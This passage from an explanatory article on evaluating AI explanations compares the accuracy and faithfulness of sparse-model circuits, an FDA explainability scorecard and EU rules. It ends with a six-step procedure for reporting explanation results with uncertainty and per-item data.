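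This curve measures explanation quality by brevity, not by faithfulness, plausibility or reference agreement. Gao and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability. But they also found that removing a circuit badly damages the model's performance on the task, which is evidence that the model uses those nodes.

But their search rewards a circuit for giving the correct answer rather than the model's answer. Zhang (2026) notes in *Sparse but Not Simpler* that this can reward a circuit for correcting the model's mistakes. This is the same fidelity-accuracy dilemma that arises in rule extraction.

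In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment on three language tasks. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of them, and the result was weaker on the third. Drori then invented a nonsense task in which the "correct" next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". Training would not have rewarded the nonsense rule, so the search probably assembled the circuit from parts of the model that did other things.

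In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. The searches for circuits used only sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person. Of 100 searches, 77 reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits failed almost completely when both names had the same gender, although the full model gave the correct word an average probability of 0.81 on such sentences.

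Drori set the removed nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits than fixing them at their averages, but later suspected that it had also made the circuits less faithful. These results are therefore a criticism of the search, not of sparse training, and they don't show how often Gao and colleagues' own circuits are unfaithful. But they show that a researcher can improve a trade-off curve by making the explanations worse. Adding a faithfulness test as a third measure would help expose this.

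The result can also depend on what researchers count. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights from trained image classifiers. Circuits in the pruned classifiers had about a third or a ninth as many weights as those in the originals. Zhang then trimmed the circuits so that all reproduced their own model's decisions equally well, and counted nodes instead of weights. The pruned models' circuits now contained a slightly larger share of all nodes than the originals' did, by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points.

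This doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, who made their models sparse during training. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) also found smaller circuits by rewriting the weights of existing language models as products of sparse matrices. They compared circuits only between replacements whose prediction losses were within 0.001 of each other. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) defines explanation quality differently, as whether a person can explain what a single weight does. Many weights in sparse models met its criteria, unlike those in dense models.

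### The FDA researchers' scorecard

Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, have proposed a scorecard for explanations in *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025). The card begins with a description of the explanation method, its intended users, its limitations and how it was validated, followed by assessments of four criteria in order.

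1. Consistency is whether the explanation stays similar after small changes to the input, such as a lower X-ray dose.
2. Plausibility here means reference agreement, with experts' marks as the reference.
3. Fidelity means faithfulness.
4. Usefulness is whether the explanation helps clinicians do their task better or faster.

Usefulness comes last because testing it requires studies with medical professionals, which are unnecessary for an explanation that has already failed an earlier criterion. The card does not specify passing scores.

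The card's criteria do not include model performance, which affects the scores only indirectly. In a demonstration, Lago and colleagues tested the fidelity of two kinds of heatmap for a model that detects breast lesions in synthetic X-rays. They altered the image or the model and checked whether the heatmap changed and whether accuracy fell. As in other perturbation tests, the model's initial accuracy does not raise the score. The usefulness criterion measures the clinician's performance, which depends partly on whether the model is right. A poor detector's explanations could therefore score high on fidelity. Adding the detector's accuracy and a four-way table for the same images would fix this.

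The order of the criteria could also hide a shortcut. If a detector relies on patient details in the background of a scan, a faithful heatmap will match none of the experts' marks. If plausibility came first and had a strict pass mark, this heatmap would fail before anyone measured its fidelity, so an auditor should test fidelity first.

### Does any regulator require both results?

None of the rules discussed here clearly requires a score for each quality. The FDA scorecard is only a proposal. The US lending rule from the first section requires accurate reasons but not a faithfulness score.

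Annex 22, a draft EU rule on AI used in manufacturing medicines, comes closer. According to the European Commission, it emphasises performance metrics and the handling of test data. Digital Journal, a news site, reports that models in critical applications must also provide feature attributions. Neither account mentions a test of whether the attributions are faithful. The guidance was still being developed when the European Medicines Agency announced a workshop on generative AI in *Good manufacturing practice*.

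### A reporting procedure

Some of these six steps follow from evidence and others are matters of judgement.

**1. Purpose (judgement).** Evaluators should say who will use the results and for what decision, then choose measures that suit that use. Experiments can't settle what readers should care about, but they show that measures need exact definitions. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) compared the circuits of dense and sparse models that predict steps in formal proofs. The circuits shared many components when a fixed rule broke ties between equally scored components, but far fewer when ties were broken at random. Sheng and Fu recommend reporting which circuit researchers extracted, how they extracted it and how they compared it with others.

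Both scores should be reported, because accuracy can hide a shortcut, as the copyright-tag classifier showed, and a faithful explanation can describe a model that is wrong. For cases where nobody knows the true answers, Groth, Cochez and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation as Evaluation*, propose measuring a system's performance by explanation quality. In a small test, language models rated explanations of predicted clinical-trial results. The explanations were meant to be sound but unclear, and two models gave them 4 out of 5 for soundness and 3 for clarity. This suggests that models can recognise some features of an argument, but not that good arguments come with correct predictions. When the true answers are unknown, it is better to report the accuracy as unknown too.

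**3. Reports should split the explanation results by whether the answer is correct (evidence).** Otherwise, a test can appear to detect bad explanations when it mostly detects wrong answers. In FaithCoT-Bench's published table, 77% of chains of thought are faithful when the answer is correct, compared with 48% when it is wrong.

**4. Matching models on accuracy where possible (evidence).** In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained 35 small language models so they could compare a sparse model with a dense one that had the same prediction loss. A language model described what activated each of 100 neurons, then used the description to predict which new texts would activate it. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model and 60.5% for the dense one. Overall predictive quality can't explain this difference, because the two models had the same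 loss.

Without matching, a model's fragility can improve the scores of its explanations even when the explanations are no better, as happened with Zhang's pruned image classifiers. In a deletion test of heatmaps, these classifiers scored better than the original, but they also lost confidence when Zhang removed pixels in random order. The heatmaps' advantage over random removal was 0.18 for the original, which was 83.7% accurate, and 0.01 for a heavily pruned version that was 61.5% accurate.

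Researchers match models on accuracy to study what makes explanations better. A hospital choosing a system should compare the candidates as they are, because their difference in accuracy matters to its choice.

**5. Give the uncertainty (evidence).** For the FaithCoT-Bench figures, simple 95% intervals are 74% to 80% for correct answers and 43% to 53% for wrong ones. These are probably too narrow, because they treat every chain as independent although only four models wrote them. An accurate model also gives few wrong answers to score. If it makes 10 mistakes in 200 questions and explains 5 of them faithfully, the interval for wrong answers is about 24% to 76%, so the evaluator needs more questions or harder ones.

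Evaluators should also say what variation the interval covers. Korznikov and colleagues report intervals of 82% to 91% for their sparse model and 55% to 65% for the matched dense one. But all 35 models started from the same random seed, so these intervals don't show how much the scores would change if the models were retrained.

**6. Publish the results for each item (judgement).** A useful file would list each question's identifier, the system's answer, the true answer, the explanation and its score. Readers could then apply their own cut-offs and weights. Angdembay and colleagues were able to split FaithCoT-Bench by correctness because its labels were public. But published questions can end up in the training data of later models, and loan files or medical scans contain private information. In those cases, evaluators can withhold the inputs and explanations and publish only the two verdicts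 for each item, which is enough to rebuild the four-way table.
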